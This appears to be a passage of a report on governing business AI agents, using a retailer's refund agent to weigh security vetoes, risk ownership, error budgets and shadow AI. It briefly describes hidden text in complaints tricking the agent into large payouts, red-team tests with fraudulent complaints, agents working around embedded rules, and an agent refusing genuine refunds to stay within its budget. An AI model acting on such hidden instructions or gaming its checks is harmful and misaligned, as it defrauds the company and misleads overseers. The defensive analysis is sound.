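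Supporters of a veto usually want to limit its use by making refusals take more work. At Microsoft, a security adviser who won't sign off must list the changes that would earn approval and help write the report if the team escalates. That should discourage vague refusals, but it doesn't help much when a reviewer keeps asking for one more test. A deadline for the review would probably help more with that.

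A veto used too often may also not last. Whoever grants the power can withdraw it, or leave it formally in place and override it. In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both refused to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam from its fuel tank might damage it beyond repair. The agency's administrator, Mike Griffin, decided to launch anyway (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, NASA had never before launched after both offices refused approval.

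Opponents can point out that NASA overrode its safety chief three years after Columbia, partly because of schedule pressure. The White House wanted the space station finished and the shuttle retired by 2010 (Harwood, 2006, *Griffin again defends launch decision on eve of liftoff*). But unlike in 1986, the objectors put their "no-go" in writing on the launch certificate, and the head of the agency heard their arguments and took responsibility for the decision. The objectors chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

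Discovery flew in July and landed safely, but that did little to settle the dispute. NASA's engineers had rated a catastrophe as probable over about 100 flights. If "probable" means an even chance, the risk on any single flight was about 0.7%, and both sides expected a safe landing.

The opposite worry is that a veto gives no protection if nobody uses it, and the shuttle's history supports this. In July 1985, after damage to a seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

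A low number of refusals isn't a reliable sign, though. A reviewer might refuse nothing because projects arrive in good shape or because nobody dares to object. A better test is whether reviews change anything. According to Lipner and Howard, the first Final Security Review significantly affected the default settings that Windows Server 2003 shipped with.

### Deciding on the refund agent

A supporter of the veto would give the refund agent a security adviser while customer service was still designing it. The security team would get its budget from headquarters and run its own attacks, writing a few thousand fraudulent complaints to see what the agent paid out. The two teams would agree on the launch criteria before any results came in. If any wording in a complaint could push a payment above its limit, the agent would not launch. It could launch with a lesser fault, such as incomplete records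 of its actions, under an exception that expired after 60 days.

If the security team refused, the agent would stay switched off unless the chief executive signed a risk acceptance. The head of customer service could appeal to the chief executive with a report that both sides had written. If the chief executive approved the launch, the CISO's objection would stay on file.

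## The case for leaving the decision to the business

At Microsoft, a business executive takes responsibility for a risk only after the security adviser has declined to approve a product. Many security chiefs would have business managers take that responsibility routinely, as they do in theory under the three lines model. The manager who benefits from a system would own its risk, and the security team would advise.

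They argue this partly because the security team sees only one side of the trade-off. Zorz (2026), in *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*, interviewed Brian Blakley, who once ran security at a company that processed $50bn a year in online payments. When his team found an urgent flaw, the company often delayed the patch on purpose, weighing the chance of an attack against the revenue it would lose by taking its payment platform offline. The head of customer service can make a similar comparison for the refund agent, because they know what it saves and how many customers would ring to complain in December if the company held every refund for 48 hours.

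The other argument is that the security chief's job has grown too big for one person. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the CISO of U.S. Bank, says no single leader can own fraud, resilience, suppliers and AI governance at scale, according to Zorz's *U.S. Bank CISO says the security role keeps growing* (2026). She sees the role as "less about direct control" and more about bringing together the people who make risk decisions. Jason Clinton, deputy CISO of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in the title of Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), though Anthropic also sells the agents he wants security chiefs to approve.

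### Accepting a risk, step by step

A risk acceptance is a written record, and a full procedure for producing one has six steps:

1. The security team writes down what could go wrong and what it would cost. "Text hidden in complaints could make the agent pay out $40m for goods that nobody returned" is a useful finding. "AI risk: high" is not, because the owner can't do anything with it.
2. Both teams list the safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. A hard cap on refunds might cut the worst case to $10m. If they disagree about the yearly chance of a disaster, they record both figures.
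3. The company names one owner, normally the person whose budget gets the saving. A committee makes a poor owner because each member can later point to the others.
4. Someone senior enough for the size of the loss signs.
5. The acceptance gets an expiry date, and also lapses if the company changes the agent's model, tools or limits.
6. Before that date, the owner and the security team compare what they expected with what happened. If nobody signs again, the agent goes off.

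The retailer might set the levels for the fourth step like this (the figures are invented):

| Worst-case loss | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Up to $250,000 | Head of customer service |
| Up to $2m | Executive in charge of operations |
| Up to $20m | Chief executive, after the executive risk committee has discussed it |
| More than $20m | Chief executive, with the board's approval |

The table uses the worst case because, with expected loss, whoever estimated the probability would also choose who signed. If the loss is capped at $10m, a 2% annual chance gives an expected loss of $0.2m a year, which would send the decision to the head of customer service. A 6% chance gives $0.6m, which would send it one level higher. A team can still get around a worst-case limit by splitting one large agent into several small ones, so the company has to add up the worst cases that each owner has accepted.

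The US government uses a similar procedure for its own computer systems. The *Risk Management Framework* (2018) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology requires a senior "authorising official" to accept a system's risk before the system runs. Staff can do the preparation, but the official can't delegate the signature.

The lapse in the fifth step matters more for agents than for older software because a supplier can change the model without the owner noticing. Blakley's team tests for such silent updates. A company that doesn't test could be relying on a signature given for an earlier version of the agent.

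### From the committee to the board

If the owner wants to sign and the CISO objects, either can escalate the dispute, usually to an AI committee first. Blakley describes one at a billion-dollar company close to the insurance business. Its members are business unit heads, operations staff, the CISO and two technology chiefs, and they vet every AI project against one goal, to grow revenue while keeping labour costs flat. They measure themselves by the share of critical projects that the company delivers within agreed limits, with material risks either fixed or "explicitly accepted by the accountable business owner". Blakley also wants them to define success before a pilot starts.

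That goal favours the refund agent, since the agent exists to save labour. The shared measure partly offsets this, because a project with an unresolved risk doesn't count as delivered. But if accepting a risk counts as much as fixing it, the committee can score well by accepting every risk.

The dispute goes next to the executive risk committee, which can compare the refund agent with the company's other risks, as an AI committee rarely can, and can offer money for a better safeguard. Above it, the board decides whether a loss of this size is tolerable. Frank Balonis, the CISO of the software company Kiteworks, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely* (2026) that his chief executive asks "when can we deploy it?", while his board asks how exposed the company is, what he is doing about it and whether he can prove that to regulators and auditors. A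 CISO will probably need a different presentation for each.

An escalation process also needs a time limit at each level, or the side that benefits from delay will keep escalating. Ten working days per level would be enough for most agents.

The top rung works only if the board has said how much risk it will take. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives, 31% felt fully aligned with their senior executives and board on acceptable AI risk. The American figure was 12%, or about five of roughly 43 respondents. The consulting firm BCG would solve the problem by making the CISO responsible for the company's cybersecurity risk appetite, leaving other teams to carry out the policy. The business could then sign off on risks only within limits set by the security team, which would bring the arrangement closer to a security veto.

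### Who really decides

Surveys describe a less orderly process. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500m in revenue. Of these, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. In addition, 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision, though some may have meant decisions made by AI systems rather than the decision to deploy them.

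Okta found that 20% of organisations leave agents to be managed ad hoc by whichever team deployed them. This resembles business ownership, but it may lack a written finding, a signature or an expiry date. Agent governance is unsettled enough that more than 30 CISOs met weekly in 2026 to write a shared toolkit for it (Damore, 2026, *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*).

None of this evidence comes from watching a committee at work, but economic theory suggests what an observer would see. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information. A chief executive who doesn't understand a proposal usually does better to follow an adviser than to guess, as long as the adviser wants roughly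 the same things. If the chief executive studies one refund-agent proposal in five closely enough to judge it, the adviser in effect decides the other four. That adviser may be the CISO, who then has real authority without a veto, or the project's sponsor, if nobody else has prepared a paper.

Their model also gives a reason not to check everything. Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns enough to decide and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate's work affects the outcome only when the boss hasn't learned enough, which happens 1 − *E* of the time. In a simple version, *e* = 1 − *E*, so the subordinate does less as the boss does more. If the boss learns enough about a fifth of proposals, nobody understands 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of them. If the boss learns enough about half, that share rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. So if a committee reopens every detail of the refund agent, its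 sponsor may stop thinking about fraud.

The argument depends on a boss and a subordinate wanting similar things. Their preferences are probably similar on which complaints the agent should handle, but much less so on whether to accept a small chance of a $40m loss.

### Two partisans and a judge

Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans may investigate a dispute better than a neutral analyst would. In their model, a company can't observe how hard people investigate, so it can only reward them according to the decision that follows.

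Suppose the refund agent is running as a small pilot. Evidence of large savings would justify expanding the pilot, and evidence of a security hole would justify closing it. If the company finds both or neither, the pilot continues unchanged. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds 40% of the time.

A neutral analyst gets credit when the analysis changes the decision. If each search for evidence succeeds 40% of the time, investigating one question earns credit 40% of the time. Investigating both earns it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because two discoveries cancel out. The second investigation adds only 8 percentage points, and an analyst who finds both pieces of evidence has a reason to hide one. If each search succeeded half the time, the second investigation would add nothing.

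If the head of customer service gets credit only when the pilot expands, and the CISO only when it closes, each has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of getting credit by investigating and no chance otherwise. The reward for investigating is then three times the analyst's reward for the second search.

This supports keeping the two teams separate and letting them argue, but it doesn't support making the head of customer service both an advocate and the judge, as the lowest level does. The model requires a judge who belongs to neither side. Defenders of business ownership can reply that a $250,000 risk isn't worth a chief executive's afternoon. That is true, and it is a reason to let the lowest level decide only small risks. Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case, so the security team needs its own access to the agent and its records.

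### What banks and the EU require

Banks have worked with a version of this arrangement for years. They use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and in 2011 US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk of relying on these models. The guidance made business units generally responsible for the risk of the models they used. In return, the regulators expected "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. They thought effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. They also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, so business units did not have complete freedom.

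The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the "standing and influence to effect any change". Its section on roles leaves out the power to restrict use. A bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for not following the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

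A footnote in the SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank that wanted its own refund agent would have to rely on its general risk rules. The regulators planned to ask for information on such systems, as the consulting firm CRA noted in July in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the "deployer", the company that uses an AI system, but doesn't specify who inside the company decides. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights,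 it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities, even if a manager is willing to accept the risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. Retail refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses in any case. The retailer's main duty would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

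### When the signature costs nothing

The arrangement assumes that the owner will feel the loss. Suppose the head of customer service earns a bonus of 10% of the $2m annual saving, or $200,000 a year, and would lose $1m in pay and prospects if the $40m loss occurred. On average, the manager gains from signing as long as the yearly chance of that loss is below 20%, while the company gains only if it is below 5%. To match the company's threshold, the manager would have to stand to lose $4m, and few people would take the job on those terms. Having someone more senior sign helps only if that person has more at stake.

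Britain has tried to attach consequences by making named senior managers at banks legally answerable to regulators for their areas. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failings in how he oversaw a key supplier, so the bank's fine was almost 600 times larger than his. The threat of a personal penalty can make a manager read a document before signing it, but the manager still has less to lose from a rare disaster than the company does.

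### When the CISO pays anyway

Security chiefs worry about the opposite, that the business owner will sign and the security chief will be blamed. Two American cases did the most to spread that fear.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security, and Sullivan tried to cover up the theft. A jury found him guilty of two felonies in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The judge later refused to end the probation early, citing the need to deter others, and Bloomberg Law's *Convicted Uber Security Chief Denied Early Probation Release* (2024) gave its end date as May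 2026. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

Tim Brown was the security chief of SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, hackers used its product to break into its customers' systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about security. A court threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim against Brown proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and can't bring them again. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to the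 law firm Freshfields.

The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach, and the SEC accused Brown of misleading investors. Neither man faced legal action over a risk that a business owner had accepted. A signed risk acceptance would not have protected Sullivan, and it would have helped Brown only if the company's public statements had matched it.

The SolarWinds case still threatened the first step of the procedure. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes an industry fear that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and so discourage CISOs from writing weaknesses down. A business owner can't accept a risk that nobody has recorded. The dismissal should reduce that fear, but only partly, because the SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

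CISOs remain worried about their own liability. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October survey of 600 CISOs by Trellix, a security vendor. It covered insider incidents, in which the damage comes from someone or something with legitimate access, and most respondents counted AI agents as insiders. 92% said their accountability for such incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Splunk's higher figure from a year earlier covered security incidents of all kinds, so the difference doesn't show that the worry is fading. Trellix also found that 74% thought their board did not clearly understand the risk, which is a problem for an escalation process that ends at the board.

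BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns* reports that 65% of CISOs said their organisation had taken steps to shield them from personal liability. Marshall Erwin, the CISO of the internet infrastructure company Fastly, thinks this is the wrong remedy. In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026), he argues that companies should align responsibility with authority across all the teams that manage risk. Insurance would pay a CISO's lawyers but wouldn't stop a chief executive from firing the CISO over a launch the CISO had advised against, though the signed record might if the board reads it.

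### A named owner for the refund agent

Under this view, the head of customer service would own the refund agent from the start, and the security team would attack it and write down what it found. If the payment system capped refunds at $30,000 a day and the finance department matched them against returned goods every week, fraudsters could take at most $210,000 before somebody noticed. The head of customer service could sign off on the agent that same day.

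Growth would need a more senior signature or a better safeguard. At $1m a day, weekly checks would leave $7m at risk, and the chief executive would have to sign. Daily checks would cut that to $1m, which the executive in charge of operations could accept. The sponsor would have a reason to ask for daily checks because they would be quicker to arrange than a meeting of the executive risk committee.

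The CISO could escalate an objection but could not block the launch. During an attack, the security team could switch the agent off for a day, and the agent's owner would then decide whether to restart it. Fraud losses would come out of the customer service budget, and any inquiry would start with the person who wanted the agent and signed for it.

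## The case for settling the question in advance

By the time a committee reviews the refund agent, both sides have a stake in the answer, no matter who makes the final decision. Some people therefore think companies should settle the terms for agents months earlier, before anyone has a launch date to defend, instead of ruling on each agent separately.

Companies can settle the question in advance in two ways. The security team can create an approved route, a tool or process that it clears once and staff can then use without a separate review. Or both teams can agree on how much failure they will tolerate and what happens when an agent exceeds that limit.

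### Why staff work around rules

The argument for approved routes starts with research on why employees ignore security policies. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow these policies. Compliance depended heavily on how much it burdened the employee personally and what the employee got out of it. People put up with inconvenience only up to a point, so Beautement and colleagues advised companies to use this limited patience, the compliance budget, where it matters most.

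If they are right, following a rule uses up patience as well as time. Customer service staff who have to fill in a form before an AI tool can tidy up their emails may be less willing to listen when the security team asks them not to paste in card numbers. But 17 interviews can't show where the limit is, or how much one annoying rule makes people less likely to follow another, so the "budget" is closer to a metaphor than a measurement.

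*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) looked at what people do when security rules don't fit their work. It analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. The interviewers asked what employees knew about the company's security policies and how they had found them in practice. Workarounds came up even though the interviewers didn't ask employees to admit to any.

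All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. But 47 said following the rules slowed their work down, and 38 sometimes made their own arrangements because IT support was slow. Thirteen talked about staff using colleagues' logins. One new team member used other people's accounts for about four months before getting access to the company's systems, just before leaving. Another employee said the first trick colleagues taught them was to have outsiders rename a file so it would get past the company's filters.

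Kirlappos and colleagues called these practices shadow security, because the employees were trying to be careful in ways the security team couldn't see. Their precautions often weren't enough. For example, one employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which doesn't stop a thief from recovering them. An earlier paper from the same research, *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), had traced non-compliance to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

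The employees were volunteers from one company, so the counts are a poor guide to how common workarounds are elsewhere. Kirlappos and colleagues also had not tested their remedy, which was for security teams to learn from the workarounds and build better-fitting rules. When they published, they were still negotiating with companies to try it. The best hint that it might work came from 19 employees who behaved securely because doing so took almost no effort. One pointed to a new office wing with shared desks, where people could not leave papers out because they did not know who would sit there the next day.

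### From refusing phones to managing them

Security departments had a similar dispute over phones and file storage. Around 2010, many refused to let employees read work email on their own phones or keep work files in Dropbox. Employees did both anyway, and managers began to call it shadow IT.

Most large companies eventually supplied a version they could control. On personal phones, management software kept work email in a separate encrypted area that the company could erase if the owner lost the phone or resigned. For files, the company bought a business version of the storage service. Employees logged in with their work accounts, and administrators could see who had shared what. In 2012, for example, IBM banned Dropbox on its staff's devices but gave employees its own file-sharing service. It also let them use their own phones if the IT department could wipe them remotely.

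The security teams gave up the decision about whether staff would use these tools and gained some control over how. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018), a journal article, uses the compliance budget to explain the appeal. People are much more likely to choose the secure option if it is the default and the insecure one takes more time or effort. This requires the managed version to be nearly as good as the forbidden one, and a clumsy company storage service would have sent people back to Dropbox.

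### Approved routes for agents

Companies are now having the same argument about shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS sells the infrastructure for such experiments and gains when companies approve them faster, but a month's wait is still about twice as long as the experiment itself.

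Companies usually start an approved route for agents by sorting them into tiers. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, the chief data officer built a decision tree based on whether a project handles personal data, whether it works in real time or in batches, and whether a person has to oversee it. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. With two possible answers to each question, there are only eight combinations, so the bank can argue about each one once. If a retailer proposed 40 agents a year and its tiers covered 30 of them, the security team could spend four times as long on each of the other ten as it could if it reviewed all 40.

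The security team also needs a register that lists every agent with its owner, its tier and the systems it can reach. Without one, nobody knows which agents to switch off when a supplier announces a flaw.

Each agent on the register should have its own login. If the refund agent used a clerk's login, the payment system would record its refunds as the clerk's, and the agent could do everything else the clerk can. Kirlappos and colleagues found new staff using other people's logins while they waited for access, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to do the same with an agent.

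Google has one of the more detailed sets of advance rules for agents that diagnose and repair faults in its own systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to an agent that handles a whole incident alone. Each agent has its own identity and gets permissions only when it needs them. An agent reaches each level only by matching the decisions of human experts on past incidents.

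The agent can't change anything directly. It sends a request to a separate gateway, which simulates the action to see what it would affect, then checks whether current conditions make it risky. If the risk is low and the agent has enough autonomy, the gateway carries out the action. If the risk is high, it passes the request to a human engineer, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all the agents' actions at once.

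Few retailers could build all of this, but they can keep an agent's limits outside the agent, for example by setting refund limits in the payment system. The AWS study recommends this because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

Many companies have given AI agents autonomy before putting full oversight in place. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action their agents take. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do.

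### Google's error budget

The best-known limit agreed in advance also comes from Google, which designed it for a dispute much like the one over agents. Google judges its developers largely on how quickly they release new features, and the engineers who keep its services running on how rarely those services fail. Any release can break something, so the reliability engineers want fewer releases than the developers do. Such teams usually reach an informal compromise, but according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, nobody can prove that the compromise reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills.

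Google replaced the compromise with a numerical target that product managers set, for example that a service should work 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the company has agreed to accept. Over 30 days, the budget is 43.2 minutes, as in Google's *Availability Table*. A monitoring system, not either team, measures the failures. Developers can keep releasing new features until the budget runs out.

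*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google template, makes exceptions only for security fixes and the most urgent bugs. If one incident uses up more than 20% of the error budget in four weeks, the team has to investigate it and name at least one urgent fix. Any dispute about the calculation goes to the chief technology officer.

Here is how an invented service with a 99.9% target might use its budget, counted over the most recent 30 days:

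| Day | What happens | Minutes lost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A faulty release | 15 | 28.2 |
| 12 | Another faulty release | 20 | 8.2 |
| 18 | A network failure | 10 | −1.8 |
| 33 | The failure on day 3 drops out of the 30-day count | 0 | 13.2 |

Releases stop on day 18 and resume on day 33. The network failure wasn't the developers' fault, but Google counts it anyway because everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up.

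This removes most of the reasons to bargain. Developers who skip a test now risk their own next launch, so they have a reason to ask for the test themselves. The reliability engineers can't insist on perfection, because Google wants a service to beat its target, "but not by much". A team that never uses its budget could have released more. Both sides also agree on the target before they know whose launch it will stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule at the last minute, an objection he couldn't have made to a temperature limit that NASA had signed a year earlier.

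O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls the developers' dispute with the reliability engineers a "structural conflict" that the error budget resolves. The budget resolves it only if somebody can stop a release, as Google concedes. The reliability engineers therefore keep their veto, and the error budget sets in advance when they may use it.

According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, everyone with a stake also has to approve the target, the people responsible for meeting it have to agree that they can, and the company has to commit in writing to acting on the result. Otherwise the target is only a reported figure. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* reports that the method can work without a separate team of reliability engineers like Google's.

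Error budgets suit failures that happen often enough for a monthly count to be meaningful and that a machine or a neutral party can count. The company must also be able to tolerate using up the whole budget. For example, 43 minutes of downtime in a phone game will annoy players, but most will come back.

### A cap and a stop rule for the refund agent

Wrongly paid refunds meet these conditions reasonably well. Suppose the agent pays out $400,000 every four weeks and clerks used to get about 1% of refunds wrong (invented figures again). The two teams could set the error budget at the same 1%, or $4,000, so that the agent's mistakes cost no more than the clerks' did. Halving the budget would save $2,000 every four weeks, or $26,000 a year, so a fix that costs more than that isn't worth making just to reduce ordinary mistakes.

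The finance department, which reports to neither team, would match refunds against returned goods every day and publish the count. The payment system would enforce a daily cap, and the agent would earn its freedom in stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Most it can pay in a day | Moves up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes refunds for a clerk to approve | Nothing on its own | Four weeks in which clerks reject fewer than 1% of its proposals |
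| 2 | Pays refunds of up to $50 | $10,000 | Eight weeks within the error budget |
| 3 | Pays refunds of up to $200 | $30,000 | A new agreement between the two teams |

If the agent overspends its budget, it drops back a stage and has to qualify again. If a single day's wrong refunds exceed the whole budget, anyone on either team can switch it off without a meeting. Disputes about what counts as a wrong refund go to the executive in charge of operations, who has five days to decide.

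The cap matters more than the budget here. If fraudsters found a wording that worked and finance took two days to notice, the retailer would lose at most $60,000 at the third stage. Even if that happened every year, the loss would be a small part of the $2m saving, so the optimist and the pessimist could both sign.

In the first stage, clerks who approve hundreds of good proposals a day will stop reading them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers who check large volumes of AI-written code to rubber-stamp it too. The security team could slip fraudulent complaints into the queue and count how many the clerks catch. If the clerks miss most of them, a low rejection rate isn't evidence that the agent's proposals are good, and the agent shouldn't move to the next stage.

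### Losses too large to budget

The error budget is almost useless against the $40m loss itself. Even on the pessimist's estimate, a four-week period has a 99.5% chance of passing without the loss, so the agent would stay within its budget and move up through the stages. If the loss then happened, it would use up the budget for the next 770 years.

The inventors of the error budget accept this limit. O'Reilly's chapter in the same handbook excludes pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from its claim that 100% is the wrong reliability target. Google's staff go further in an article for USENIX, an association of computer systems engineers. They write that some losses in Google's products now need "error budgets of zero", including privacy breaches and data loss. The refund agent reads customers' names and addresses, so the retailer would also need a budget of zero for some losses, since it makes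 no sense to allow a certain number of leaks a month.

To prevent these losses, Google increasingly identifies a system's dangerous states in advance and designs controls to keep the system out of them. For a retailer, one such state would be one in which an agent can send money to an account that didn't pay for the goods. The retailer can prevent it by letting the payment system refund only the original card, up to the original price. A stranger who tricks the agent then gets nothing, and a dishonest customer can get back only what they spent. The retailer might also let the agent see only the order it is handling, so that it can't leak a customer list.

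Such controls can fail unnoticed. The USENIX article describes Google software that automatically reduced the computing quota of services that seemed to use less than their share. In 2021 it received wrong usage figures for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage. Similarly, holding refunds for 48 hours protects the retailer only if somebody looks at the held payments.

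Google still uses error budgets, and its gateway for agents factors in a service's remaining budget when assessing whether an action is risky. Papapanagiotou and colleagues still call error budgets an industry standard. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds a chapter on safety engineering for major outages in which no single component fails. Supporters of settling the question in advance can therefore use an error budget for small mistakes and a hard limit for disasters. The hard limit has to work the first time, but monthly counts won't show whether it would.

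### Gaming the numbers

Once a number determines the outcome of a dispute, both sides will try to influence that number. The simplest way is to change the target. Google accepts that a team having trouble launching features may loosen its target, which gives it more budget. That can be sensible if customers don't mind, but it can also be a way around the stop rule. Thurgood's template sets a date for revisiting the policy, about a year after approval. A retailer could allow changes only on such a date, and never while the agent is over its budget.

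People can also argue about what counts as a failure. Thurgood's template requires a team to work on reliability if errors it misclassified would have made it miss its target. For the refund agent, leaving a type of error out of the count is the bigger risk. If only wrong payments count, the adoption team can stay within its error budget by making the agent refuse genuine complaints, and nobody would notice the harm until customers left. The two teams would have to count wrongly refused refunds as well, perhaps by having clerks recheck a random 200 refusals a week.

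Tiers have a similar problem, since the team that wants the agent usually answers the questions that determine its tier. A project lead who knows that keeping a human involved leads to a lower tier will promise to do so, but that person may be a clerk who has four seconds to review each refund. Checking a sample of the answers after launch would catch some of these cases.

Companies also make exceptions when following the rule would be too disruptive. If a single outage uses up a month's budget in a day, the strict rule would freeze releases for a month, which Google Cloud (2018) says "may not be acceptable" in practice. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically. In another example, one outage uses 70% of a service's 30-day budget and, together with smaller errors, pushes it over the limit. If the reliability engineers judge that kind of failure rare enough or already under control,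 they can declare the service back within its target and continue releases. Google Cloud chose this policy to favour development speed.

Letting engineers grant exceptions is reasonable for a website, where they are the ones woken up by the next outage. It is more dangerous when the person who can waive the rule also wants the launch. After the seal damage of 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later shuttle launches, and Mulloy waived it six times. This is a reason to require the CISO's agreement to any exception for the refund agent, and to tell the executive in charge of operations about each one.

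### Routes that lag behind the tools

An approved route covers the tools that existed when the security team approved it. AI suppliers release new models every few months, and a customer service team whose approved agent runs on last year's model will soon find out what a rival's agent can do. Waiting for the security team to update the route takes effort, and effort drove the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed to use workarounds.

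The usual answer is to approve the conditions instead of the product. Any model could run the refund agent as long as it used its own login and went through the payment system's caps. The caps apply to every model, so changing the model doesn't require a new security review of them. It may still require a new trial, because a different model will make different mistakes and the old model's error count will be a poor guide to them. The retailer could return the agent to the first stage for four weeks after each change of model, which would delay the benefits of each upgrade but require no one's permission.

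This works less well for an agent that needs a kind of access nobody has considered. Suppose the head of customer service wants the refund agent to negotiate, offering customers a discount on their next order if they keep the faulty goods. The $200 limit doesn't cover promises of future discounts, and finance can't match them against returned goods. The two teams could agree that any unclassified agent starts at the first stage, with a clerk approving everything, and that the security team must assign it a tier within ten working days. But somebody still has to decide what the new tier should allow, and by then the head of customer service may have promised the savings.

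## Do bans change what employees do? The surveys of shadow AI

Supporters of a security veto assume that refusing an AI tool keeps it out of the company. Many supporters of speed, and of approved routes, expect employees to use the tool anyway, on a personal account or their own phone, where the security team can't see what they do with it. If they are right, a retailer that rejects the refund agent may end up with clerks running home-made ones under their own logins.

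Most of the evidence comes from surveys of shadow AI, few of which asked about bans. The results range from about a quarter of employees to more than nine-tenths of executives.

### Why the figures differ

The security news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed Americans in August 2025, and 59% said they used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, according to MarketingProfs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that only 10% said their company strictly prohibited such tools. Another 23% said there was no policy, 16% didn't know whether there was one, and 16% said the company actively encouraged unapproved tools. Even if everyone under a strict ban ignored it, they would make up at most about one in six of the people using unapproved tools. A year later, CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that most companies still had no official AI policy.

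In the Cybernews survey, 59% of respondents used unapproved AI tools, and 57% of those users said their direct manager knew about the tools and supported them. The rest, about a quarter of all respondents, used them without a manager's backing. People who want business managers to own AI risks could argue that managers already make these decisions, but without a written finding or a signature.

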